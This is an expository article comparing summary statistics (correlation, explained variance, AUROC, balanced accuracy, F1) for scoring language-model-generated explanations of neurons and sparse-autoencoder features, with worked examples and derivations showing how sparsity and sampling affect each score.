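# Choosing a summary statistic for neuron-explanation scores: correlation, explained variance, AUROC and balanced accuracy

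## How an explanation is turned into a score

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its neurons has a numerical value, called its activation, at every token. If a neuron's activation is high on the names of months and zero nearly everywhere else, "names of months" is a reasonable explanation of that neuron. Language models can write explanations far faster than people can check them, so researchers test how well an explanation predicts activations on new text. They summarize the result as a single number, but they disagree on which number to use.

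The same procedure works for neurons and for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active components out of many thousands. Interest in SAEs grew because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes any short description of it partly wrong. "Unit" will mean either a neuron or an SAE feature, since both give one activation value per token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a good explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. By that definition, an explanation has to identify which inputs activate the unit and which do not. Measuring the unit's effect on the model's output requires different tests.

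### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It uses three models, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe their roles in *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The team ran it on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 texts with the highest activations. The explainer, GPT-4, read texts like these with the activations marked and wrote a short description of the neuron. The simulator, also GPT-4, then received the description and some further text without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. A statistic compares these predictions with the actual activations.

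For each token, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and its prediction is the probability-weighted mean. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give a prediction of 1.1. The main score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations, computed once over the pooled tokens of all the evaluation texts. Averaging a separate correlation for each text would give a different score.

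Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the procedure to SAE features and reported scores for the first five features in one dictionary. An explanation about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about parts of personal names scored 0.33, and the vague "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no relation.

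The evaluation texts must differ from the texts the explainer saw, or the score will partly measure memorisation. The simulator must also be competent, because a good explanation gets a low score if the simulator is weak. For example, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

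### Why activations are awkward data

Most activations are zero, especially for SAE features, because training pushes the autoencoder to use few of them at a time. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features are active on a given token, out of dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000. Over 10 million tokens, they found that about 30% of the features in one large SAE fired no more than 200 times, while 15% never fired. The nonzero values vary a good deal, and a few large ones can account for most of the variance.

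Random text is poorly suited to testing an explanation, because a modest sample may contain no active tokens. Atkinson and Feucht give this as one reason why Bills and colleagues also report scores on a top-and-random sample, which mixes a unit's highest-activating texts with random ones. The other reason is that a neuron with several meanings may have no simple explanation over its whole range. Using the mixture means scoring needs fewer texts, but it also changes what some statistics measure.

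The simulated and true activations are also on different scales. A simulated 8 means roughly "close to this unit's maximum", while the true activations are in the network's own units. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only once both are on a common scale.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation, the task of predicting an activation value for every token, takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary for SAE features. Because these features activate so sparsely, they reason, a crude predictor would capture most of the variance by giving zero when the feature should be inactive and the feature's average non-zero activation when it should be active. They therefore propose scoring an explanation as a classifier that separates active text from inactive text.

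In detection, the scoring model is given the explanation and a whole passage, and predicts whether the passage activates the unit, without having to identify the token responsible. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the activating tokens. An explanation that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, particularly if the word is common.

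Simulation produces graded predictions, while detection and fuzzing normally produce yes/no answers, although the probability that the scoring model gives to "yes" can also be used as a grade. Paulo and colleagues also propose two tasks with graded output that need less compute. Embedding scoring measures the similarity between the explanation and a passage in the vector space of a small text-encoding model, and surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage.

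Detection and fuzzing are appealing largely because they are cheaper than simulation. By one estimate, using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and about $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. That form needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which the providers of leading closed models do not offer. Without them, simulation has to proceed token by token, which costs about $18,700.

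### The statistics on eight tokens

Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i, sᵢ for the prediction, and ā and s̄ for their means over n tokens. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and it has no value if the simulator predicts the same number everywhere. Raw explained variance takes the predictions as they stand and compares their squared error with the spread of the truth:

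raw explained variance = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a constant prediction of the mean, and it has no lower bound. If the predictions are first given the best linear rescaling, the result is calibrated explained variance, which equals r².

The remaining statistics need a rule for which tokens count as active. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random active token has a higher prediction than a random inactive one:

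AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / (active tokens × inactive tokens)

Balanced accuracy needs a yes/no prediction as well. Let TP and FN be the active tokens that the prediction catches and misses, and TN and FP the inactive tokens that it rightly leaves alone and wrongly includes:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The first fraction in the brackets is recall, the share of active tokens that the explanation covers. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of covered tokens that are active. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. "Stop after don't" has high precision but low recall because it is too narrow. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). AUPRC, the area under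 the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision and recall over every possible cut-off on the predictions.

For example, a unit's true activations on eight tokens could be (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6), and the simulator's predictions could be (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 8). If any non-zero value counts as active, whether true or predicted, the simulator correctly predicts that the last two tokens are active but wrongly predicts that the sixth is too. Its predictions for the last two tokens are also too high by 2 each.

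| Statistic | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (r) | 40 / √(32 × 64) | 0.884 |
| Calibrated explained variance (r²) | 1600 / 2048 | 0.781 |
| Raw explained variance | 1 − 24/32 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 11.5 / 12 | 0.958 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (2/2 + 5/6) | 0.917 |
| Plain accuracy | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| Precision; recall | 2/3; 2/2 | 0.667; 1 |
| F1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| AUPRC | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 | 0.833 |
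| Spearman correlation (Pearson on ranks) | 22.75 / √(24.5 × 31.5) | 0.819 |

The same predictions therefore score from 0.25 on raw explained variance to a perfect 1 on recall. The false alarm on the sixth token accounts for 16 of the 24 points of squared error used to calculate raw explained variance. It is also one of the three covered tokens used to calculate precision. It has little effect on AUROC because it creates only one tie among twelve pairs.

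Balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off. If a prediction had to exceed 4 to count as active, the simulator would miss the seventh token, and balanced accuracy would fall from 0.917 to 0.75. AUROC needs no cut-off for the predictions, but it still needs one for the true activations. When the predictions are only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, because an active and an inactive token with the same prediction are tied and count half.

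The example also gives some support to yes/no scoring. A predictor that assigned 4, the average active value, to both active tokens and zero to the rest would reach a raw explained variance of 0.75 without distinguishing the 2 from the 6. How well this holds for a real unit depends on how widely its non-zero activations vary.

### Who uses which statistic

Oikarinen and colleagues surveyed 19 studies of neuron explanations and put the studies' evaluations into a common notation. Most studies used one or two statistics, typically without justifying the choice. The survey's table lists Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples for Bills and colleagues. It lists Spearman correlation on the same kind of sample for two Anthropic papers on SAE features, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton and colleagues (2024). Huang and colleagues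 (2023) tested explanations of language-model neurons as yes/no claims and used F1.

Most human studies show people a unit's top-activating inputs and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, because the calculation leaves out inactive inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier crowdsourced work and uses correlation instead.

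For detection and fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues report accuracy on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, with the active ones spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength. Accuracy is π × recall + (1 − π) × (accuracy on inactive passages), where π is the share of active passages in the sample. Here π = ½, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Embedding and surprisal scores use AUROC.

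SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, also uses accuracy. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe its interpretability score as the "average precision" of a language model's verdicts. That phrase usually refers to the area under the precision-recall curve, but their formula gives the share of verdicts that are correct. Unlike balanced accuracy, that share depends on the mix of active and inactive items.

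| Work | Task | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | Simulation, top-and-random sample | Pearson correlation |
| Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | Simulation, top-and-random sample | Spearman correlation |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes/no claims about text | F1 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Detection, fuzzing | Accuracy at π = ½, i.e. balanced accuracy |
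| Paulo and colleagues | Embedding, surprisal | AUROC |
| SAEBench | Yes/no verdicts on sequences | Plain accuracy |

Scores in different rows of this table are not directly comparable. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, while a balanced accuracy of 0 means every verdict is wrong. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5.

### What the score is for

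A modest use of a score is to choose between explanations of the same unit. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's activations on them. Because the unit and the evaluation texts stay the same in this comparison, the statistic only has to rank the better explanation higher, and the absolute score doesn't matter. To rank explanations correctly, it must penalize those that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

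Ranking neurons also requires scores that are comparable from one neuron to another. The same announcement covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and singles out over 1,000 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Using one cut-off treats a score of 0.8 as equally good for a neuron that fires on one token in twenty and one that fires on one in a hundred thousand. If the statistic varies with firing rate, the ranking will partly reflect how often each neuron fires.

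Comparisons between methods use scores averaged over many units. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons, random directions and two classical decompositions by the mean score of 150 units from each. Atkinson and Feucht describe a case where Bills and colleagues optimised directions in one layer to be explainable and reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's ordinary neurons. Averaging cancels random error but not any systematic effect of the firing rate, and the methods being compared often have different firing rates. The 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues compared had about 16,000 features each, with between roughly 50 and 820 active per token, so the average firing rate ranged from about 0.3% to 5%.

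Averaging scores across units can also make two statistics rank methods differently, even if they rank explanations identically on every unit. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 and intersection over union (IoU), which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), always rank explanations identically, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). Suppose one method gets an IoU of 0.5 on each of two units and a rival gets 1 and 0.1. The rival has a higher mean IoU (0.55 versus 0.5) but a lower mean F1 (0.59 versus 0.67).

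## What correlation and explained variance reward

Doubling every prediction in the eight-token example, from (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 8) to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 16), leaves the Pearson correlation at 0.884. Raw explained variance falls from 0.25 to −5.25, because the squared error grows from 24 to 200 while the spread of the true activations stays at 32. The predictions still rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in scale.

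### Scale and shift

Replacing each prediction s with αs + β, where α is positive, leaves r unchanged. The mean prediction becomes αμs + β, so β drops out of every deviation from the mean and each deviation is multiplied by α. The numerator and denominator of r are therefore both multiplied by α, which cancels. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives this proof and notes that other increasing transformations generally do change r. For instance, squaring the eight predictions keeps them in the same order but raises r from 0.884 to 0.962, because it widens the gap between the strongest prediction and the rest.

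Rescaling the true activations doesn't change r either, so a unit whose activations peak at 50 has no advantage over one whose activations peak at 0.5. This matters when researchers search for explainable directions, as Bills and colleagues did to reach their average of 0.718. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the search held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction along the gradient of the correlation. Lengthening a direction multiplies all its activations by a constant, so the search could improve the score only by rotating the direction.

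Because r does not depend on scale, researchers can also use it to compare activations with quantities that are not activations. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, rescale the simulated values to between 0 and 1 and treat them as labels for whether the concept is present.

### Where the two statistics part

A short derivation gives the exact difference between them. Write μs and μa for the mean prediction and mean true activation, and σs and σa for their standard deviations. The mean squared error is the variance of the difference a − s plus the square of its mean:

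mean squared error = σa² + σs² − 2rσaσs + (μs − μa)²

Dividing by σa², subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

raw explained variance = r² − (r − σs/σa)² − ((μs − μa)/σa)²

The first term measures how strongly the predictions are linearly associated with the true values. The second penalizes the wrong spread, and the third penalizes the wrong mean. Neither penalty can be negative, so raw explained variance never exceeds r².

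The formula comes from weather forecasting. Allan Murphy set it out in a 1988 paper on skill scores based on the mean square error. climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts against observations, cites that paper for its version of the score. Forecasters call the wrong-spread term conditional bias and the wrong-mean term unconditional bias. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, Murphy listed association, bias and accuracy as separate attributes among the nine that make a good forecast.

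The eight-token predictions show how much the penalties can matter:

| Predictions | r² | Wrong spread | Wrong mean | Raw explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.781 | 0.281 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doubled | 0.781 | 3.781 | 2.25 | −5.25 |
| Halved | 0.781 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.75 |
| As given, plus 1 | 0.781 | 0.281 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Best linear rescaling | 0.781 | 0 | 0 | 0.781 |

The spread penalty is zero when σs = rσa, so an imperfect simulator scores best when its predictions vary less than the true activations. If its predictions have the same mean and spread as the true activations, raw explained variance is 2r − 1, which is negative whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.147, the average that Bills and colleagues found for ordinary neurons in the layer they searched, it would be −0.71. A simulator can therefore score worse than a constant guess even when its explanation carries some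 information.

OpenAI's simulator takes the probability-weighted mean of the possible activation levels, but those levels are not in the unit's own scale. If they were, and the probabilities were correct, the predictions would have the right mean and exactly the reduced spread that the formula calls for, so taking this mean is the right remedy in principle.

### The case for calibration

OpenAI's scoring code, in the file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, describes the simulated 0–10 scale as arbitrary. It reports r for that reason, because penalizing simulated values for being in the wrong unit would not measure how good the explanation is. The code makes r the preferred score but also stores R² and an absolute-error score, 1 − mean|a − s| / mean|a|. Like R², the absolute-error score depends on scale. For the eight tokens it is exactly 0, the same as for a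 simulator that predicts zero everywhere.

Calibration removes the problem of units. For the eight tokens, the best-fitting line from simulated to true activations is 0.625s − 0.25. It turns a predicted 8 into 4.75 and a predicted 4 into 2.25, and the squared error falls from 24 to 7. Explained variance is then 1 − 7/32 = 0.781, which equals r². As Chen notes, OpenAI's calibration step leaves r unchanged as long as the fitted slope is positive. Calibrated explained variance can therefore be computed from r, which also gives the sign of the relation.

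This is a good argument for preferring r to raw explained variance when simulations are uncalibrated. It is a weaker argument that scale doesn't matter, because the best line is fitted to the same activations used to compute the score. Overfitting is a small part of the problem, because randomly shuffling the predictions over n tokens would give an average r² of 1/(n − 1), which is negligible for thousands of tokens. The bigger concern is that the line may not fit other text.

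EleutherAI's "stop" feature has an overly broad explanation, "the word stop". Suppose the activation is 1 whenever the feature fires. If it fires on half the uses of "stop" in a sample, the best calibrated prediction for the word is 0.5, and explained variance is about 0.5 if the word is rare. If it fires on only one use in fifty in ordinary text, keeping the prediction at 0.5 gives an explained variance of about −11.5. Refitting the line lowers the prediction to 0.02 and raises explained variance to about 0.02. Computing r² on each sample is equivalent to refitting each time, so it correctly shows that the explanation is much worse on ordinary text but hides the failure of the first calibration.

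In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein examined the anomaly correlation, which forecasters use to compare predicted and observed departures from the historical average. They concluded that its square measures potential skill rather than actual skill. Similarly, r² for a neuron explanation is the explained variance that its predictions could achieve with the right scale and offset.

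Squaring a correlation removes its sign. The vague explanation that Cunningham and colleagues scored at −0.11 has an r² of 0.012, the same as an explanation with a score of +0.11. When the score is negative, the fitted line slopes downward, so calibration has in effect replaced the explanation with its opposite. Squaring can also change which method has the higher average. A method with correlations of 0.5 and 0.5 on two units has a higher mean r than one with 0.8 and 0.1 (0.5 against 0.45), but a lower mean r² (0.25 against 0.325).

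Some uses need predictions that already have the right scale. Ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard in the work of Bills and colleagues, replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated values and then runs the rest of the network. Predictions twice as large as the real activations disturb the network in a way that r does not measure.

A straight line may also be the wrong correction. According to the comments in *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, the simulated and real scales are not necessarily linearly related. If a simulator gives a 5 to tokens at a tenth of the unit's maximum, r is lower than it would be with a better conversion between the scales, even if every token is in the right order.

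### The weight of strong activations

Tokens contribute to r according to how far they lie from the mean. In the eight-token example, the last token, with an activation of 6, accounts for 30 of the 40 in the numerator. Suppose the simulator had predicted 0 for one of the two active tokens, with its other predictions unchanged. Missing the token with activation 2 would lower r from 0.884 to 0.808, while missing the token with activation 6 would lower it to exactly 0. Balanced accuracy would be 0.667 in both cases.

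This weighting limits what an explanation can score if it describes when a unit fires but not how strongly. Suppose the explanation identifies the active tokens perfectly, so the simulator predicts 1 on all of them and 0 elsewhere. Let π be the share of active tokens in the sample, μ the mean of the active values, and κ their standard deviation divided by μ. The three quantities in the correlation are then:

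- covariance of prediction and truth: π(1 − π)μ
- variance of the predictions: π(1 − π)
- variance of the true activations: πμ²(1 − π + κ²)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Chen derives this formula for a rule that predicts 1 on the middle token of every passage, but it holds whenever the unit is inactive on every token where the prediction is 0.

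| κ | r when firing is very rare | r when half the tokens are active | AUROC and balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1 |

Exponentially distributed active values, with many weak activations and a few strong ones, have κ = 1. If a unit with such values fires rarely, an explanation that predicts exactly when it fires, but not how strongly, has a correlation of 0.71. To reach 0.8, the cut-off OpenAI used to identify its best-explained neurons, κ would have to be 0.75 or less, unless the explanation also predicted something about strength. Ranking units by r therefore favours those whose active values are fairly even.

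We can also use the formula to test Paulo and colleagues' claim that a crude on/off predictor would capture most of a feature's variance. The predictor's explained variance is (1 − π)/(1 − π + κ²), which is more than half only if κ² is less than 1 − π, so for rare features κ must be below 1. The claim therefore holds for features with fairly even activations but not for those with very uneven ones.

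Correlation can be higher for an explanation that makes a mistake about when the unit fires than for one that doesn't. In the eight-token example the active values are 2 and 6, so κ = 0.5 and π = 0.25, and an on/off simulator that predicts 1 on exactly those two tokens has r = 0.866. The original simulator has r = 0.884, because it predicts a higher value for the 6 than for the 2, despite a false alarm on the sixth token. The on/off simulator scores 1 on both AUROC and balanced accuracy, while the original scores 0.958 and 0.917. Someone who wants to know which inputs activate the unit should prefer the on/off simulator, but there is a reason to prefer the original if the goal is to know how strongly the unit responds.

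### Ranks and tied zeros

Spearman correlation, which the two Anthropic papers on SAE features used, replaces each value with its rank before computing a correlation. Any increasing transformation therefore leaves it unchanged, and an activation of 600 counts no more than one of 6 if either would be the largest in the sample. But SAE features are zero on nearly every token. Tied values share their average rank, so all the inactive tokens have the same true rank, while the simulator's probability-weighted means are rarely identical. It might predict 0.01 for one inactive token and 0.03 for another, which gives them different predicted ranks.

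Suppose a simulator's predictions for the eight tokens were (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 2, 6). The Pearson correlation would be above 0.999, but the Spearman correlation would be only 0.764, because the first six tokens have tied true activations but six different predicted ranks. The original simulator has a higher Spearman correlation, 0.819, despite its false alarm. Rounding the near-perfect predictions to whole numbers would restore the ties and raise their Spearman correlation to 1.

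More generally, if t of the n true activations are tied at zero and no two predictions are equal, the highest possible Spearman correlation is

√[1 − (t³ − t) / (n³ − n)]

In a large sample with 1% of tokens active, this ceiling is about 0.17, even for a simulator that ranks every active token above every inactive one and orders the active tokens perfectly. So a sparse feature's Spearman score can depend more on how the simulator handles near-zero predictions than on the content of the explanation.

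GPT-2's activation function seldom returns an exact zero, so inactive tokens have tiny but distinct values, and Spearman correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the strong ones. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that GPT-4's published simulations had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.083 and a mean Pearson correlation of 0.160. Noise among the inactive tokens would produce such a gap, but the gap alone doesn't prove that noise is the cause.

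### Pooling tokens from many texts

A simulator can do well on OpenAI's pooled correlation in two ways: by predicting which texts have a high average activation, or by predicting which tokens within a text are the active ones. Chen separates the two with an identity:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

- η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.
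- r_b is the correlation between the texts' average true activations and their average predictions, with each text weighted by its number of tokens.
- r_w is the correlation that remains, over all tokens pooled, after subtracting each text's own average from its true activations and from its predictions.

The first product is the within-text part of the score, and the second is the between-text part. The identity holds because deviations from a text's average sum to zero over that text, so they have zero covariance with anything constant across it.

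Suppose the eight tokens come from two texts of four tokens each. The first text has true activations (0, 0, 0, 0) and predictions (0, 0, 0, 0), and the second has true activations (0, 0, 2, 6) and predictions (0, 4, 4, 8). The average true activations are 0 and 2, and the difference between them accounts for 8 of the total sum of squares of 32, so η² = 0.25. The average predictions are 0 and 4, and the difference accounts for 32 of 64, so η̂² = 0.5. The between-text correlation r_b is 1 because there are only two texts and both averages are higher in the second. The within-text correlation r_w is 24/√(24 × 32) = 0.866. The within-text part is 0.866 × √0.75 × √0.5 = 0.530 and the between-text part is 1 × √0.25 × √0.5 = 0.354, which add up to the overall correlation of 0.884.

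A simulator that only identified the second text as the active one, and predicted 1 on all of its tokens, would score 0.5 here. In general, predictions that are constant within each text score at most η, which they reach when they equal each text's true average. Adding a constant to every prediction in the active texts can therefore raise a pooled score without locating the active tokens any better. For one simulator that Chen tested, most of the lead over GPT-4 came from the between-text part.

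The size of η depends on how a unit's activations cluster within texts. Suppose each text has 64 tokens, and half the texts are silent while the other half contain some equally strong active tokens. If each active text has one active token, η is 0.09. With 16 active tokens it is 0.38, and with all 64 active it is 1. Text-level prediction therefore scores low for a unit that responds to one rare word. For a unit that responds to a topic, it may be what a good explanation should provide, so a high between-text part is not in itself a sign of a bad explanation.

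Averaging a separate correlation for each text would remove the between-text part. But the correlation is undefined on silent texts, so the average could not penalize false alarms there. The pooled r_w does penalize them, because predictions that vary within a silent text increase the predictions' variance without adding covariance.

### What algebra leaves open

These formulas give the weight that r puts on strong activations, but whether that weight is appropriate is an empirical question. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its weaker activations are often very different from those behind the strongest. So an explanation that fits the peaks could have a high correlation and still miss most of what the neuron does.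 However, this finding is about total effect, and peaks are rare, so each one could still matter more than a typical weak activation.

Algebra also cannot determine κ or η for a particular unit, or show that a calibration will hold on new text. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text that differs from the scoring text, because they describe only a correlation.

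## How rare firing affects each statistic

If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, an explanation that never predicts any activity is right on 99.9% of tokens. The statistics differ mainly in how they treat the inactive tokens. The difference is easiest to see in the binary case, where the feature's activation on each token is either 1 or 0 and the explanation either predicts activity or doesn't.

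### Two identities for yes/no predictions

Let R be recall and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of inactive items that the explanation wrongly covers. Balanced accuracy is then ½(1 + R − f). As noted earlier, AUROC then has the same value. The prediction orders a pair of one active and one inactive item correctly if it covers only the active item, which happens in a share R(1 − f) of the pairs. It ties the pair if it covers both items or neither. Counting ties as half gives

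AUROC = R(1 − f) + ½[Rf + (1 − R)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + R − f)

Correlation also depends on the positive share π and on q, the share of items that the explanation covers. The covariance is the share of items that are both active and covered, πR, minus the product πq. Since q = πR + (1 − π)f, the covariance works out as π(1 − π)(R − f). Dividing by the two standard deviations, and noting that R − f = 2·BA − 1, where BA is balanced accuracy, gives

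r = (2·BA − 1) · √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) derives this formula. The Matthews coefficient is Pearson correlation on yes/no data. Adding randomly chosen inactive items to a sample lowers π but leaves R and f the same on average, so r changes while balanced accuracy stays the same on average.

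Real activations vary in strength. If that strength is unrelated to which active tokens the explanation covers, r is the value above multiplied by √[(1 − π)/(1 − π + κ²)], the ceiling derived earlier for on/off predictions. This factor is the same for every explanation of a unit on a given sample, so it doesn't change their ranking.

### A broad and a narrow explanation

One EleutherAI feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In this example, we assume that it fires on 1,000 tokens in a million (a firing rate p of 0.001), that "stop" occurs 2,000 times, and that half of the firings follow "don't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers 1,000 inactive tokens as well as all 1,000 active ones. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it covers only 500 of the active tokens, though no inactive ones. The table gives scores for both explanations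 on natural text and on a sample made up of half active tokens and half random inactive tokens.

| Statistic | Natural text: broad | Natural text: narrow | Half active: broad | Half active: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation (r) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.999 | 0.577 |
| Raw explained variance | −0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.998 | 0 |
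| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.9995 | 0.667 |
| AUPRC | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |

On natural text, the statistics rank the two explanations differently. Balanced accuracy is much higher for the broad one, raw explained variance is higher for the narrow one, and r and F1 are each the same for both to three decimal places. The r values match because the broad explanation has about twice the value of 2·BA − 1 but covers four times as many tokens, which halves the square root in the formula for r.

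Balanced accuracy and raw explained variance disagree because they weight mistakes differently. With yes/no data, every mistake adds 1 to the squared error, so raw explained variance depends only on the number of mistakes, which is 1,000 for the broad explanation and 500 for the narrow one. Balanced accuracy divides misses by the number of active tokens and false alarms by the number of inactive ones. At this firing rate, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false alarms. An explanation that caught every firing would have to cover half of the million tokens before its balanced accuracy fell to the narrow explanation's 0.75. Its precision would then be 0.002 and its correlation 0.03.

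The problem gets worse as firing gets rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues derive the loss in balanced accuracy from doubling a perfect explanation's coverage as p/(2(1 − p)), which goes to zero with p, whereas the loss from halving its coverage is always 0.25. The same broad and narrow explanations at other firing rates give:

| Firing rate (p) | Balanced accuracy: broad | Balanced accuracy: narrow | r: broad | r: narrow |
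|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.688 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 0.75 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

At a firing rate of one in ten, balanced accuracy drops by more than 0.05 when an explanation is so broad that half of the tokens it covers are inactive. At one in ten thousand, such an explanation's score is indistinguishable from a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments with altered labels on real networks match this calculation.

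### What a half-active sample hides

The right half of the first table shows that changing the sample can also reverse the ranking of the two explanations, even though the explanations and the feature stay the same. Under raw explained variance, the narrow explanation scores 0.4995 on natural text and the broad one scores −0.001. On the half-active sample, the narrow explanation scores 0 and the broad one scores 0.998. Under correlation, the two tie on natural text, but the broad explanation has a wide lead on the half-active sample.

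For a unit that fires rarely, and explanations that cover few tokens, the formulas become simple enough to show why. Here P is precision on natural text:

| Statistic | Natural text | Half the items active, random negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | ½(1 + R) | ½(1 + R) |
| r | √(PR) | √[R/(2 − R)] |
| F1 | 2PR/(P + R) | 2R/(1 + R) |
| Raw explained variance | R(2 − 1/P) | 2R − 1 |

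On natural text, r is the geometric mean of precision and recall, and raw explained variance is positive only if more than half of the tokens the explanation covers are active. On the sample where half the tokens are active, none of the formulas depends on precision, so all four statistics measure recall on different scales. Switching from balanced accuracy to r or F1 therefore does not help detect a broad explanation if the negatives are random.

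A small random sample will usually miss the broad explanation's false positives. The explanation wrongly covers about one inactive token in a thousand, so 50 random negatives would contain 0.05 false positives on average. About 95% of such samples contain none, and in those the broad explanation gets a perfect score on every statistic.

Detection is less affected by this because it scores whole passages. If the false alarms fell independently, about 6% of inactive 64-token passages would contain one, or about three in a sample of 50, and balanced accuracy would be 0.97. That is still a small penalty for an explanation that is wrong half the time it applies. For a feature ten times rarer, the 50 inactive passages would again be unlikely to contain any false alarms.

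In top-and-random samples for simulation, the share of active tokens lies between that of natural text and that of the half-active sample. If five of ten 64-token fragments contain one active token each and the other five contain none, 5 of the 640 tokens are active, about eight times the natural rate. The 635 inactive tokens would include 0.64 false alarms on average, so the broad explanation's correlation would be about 0.94, compared with 0.707 on natural text. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude more generally that oversampling highly activating inputs moves correlation towards recall. EleutherAI's claim that simulation favours recall is consistent with this.

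Using only the strongest activations adds a separate distortion. If the narrow explanation described the strongest half of the firings, the top fragments would contain no misses, and the explanation would also look perfect. Sampling active items from the whole range of strengths, as Paulo and colleagues do for detection, prevents this, but the false alarms are still missing.

### Samples in which nothing fires

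Random text avoids these distortions, but a small sample may contain no firings. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on 640 tokens. If a feature has a firing rate of 0.0001 and its firings are independent, 640 random tokens have a 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰, or about 6%, chance of including any. In the other 94% of samples, the true activations never vary, so r is undefined. A 95% chance of at least one firing would require about 30,000 tokens, and more if the firings cluster in a few texts.

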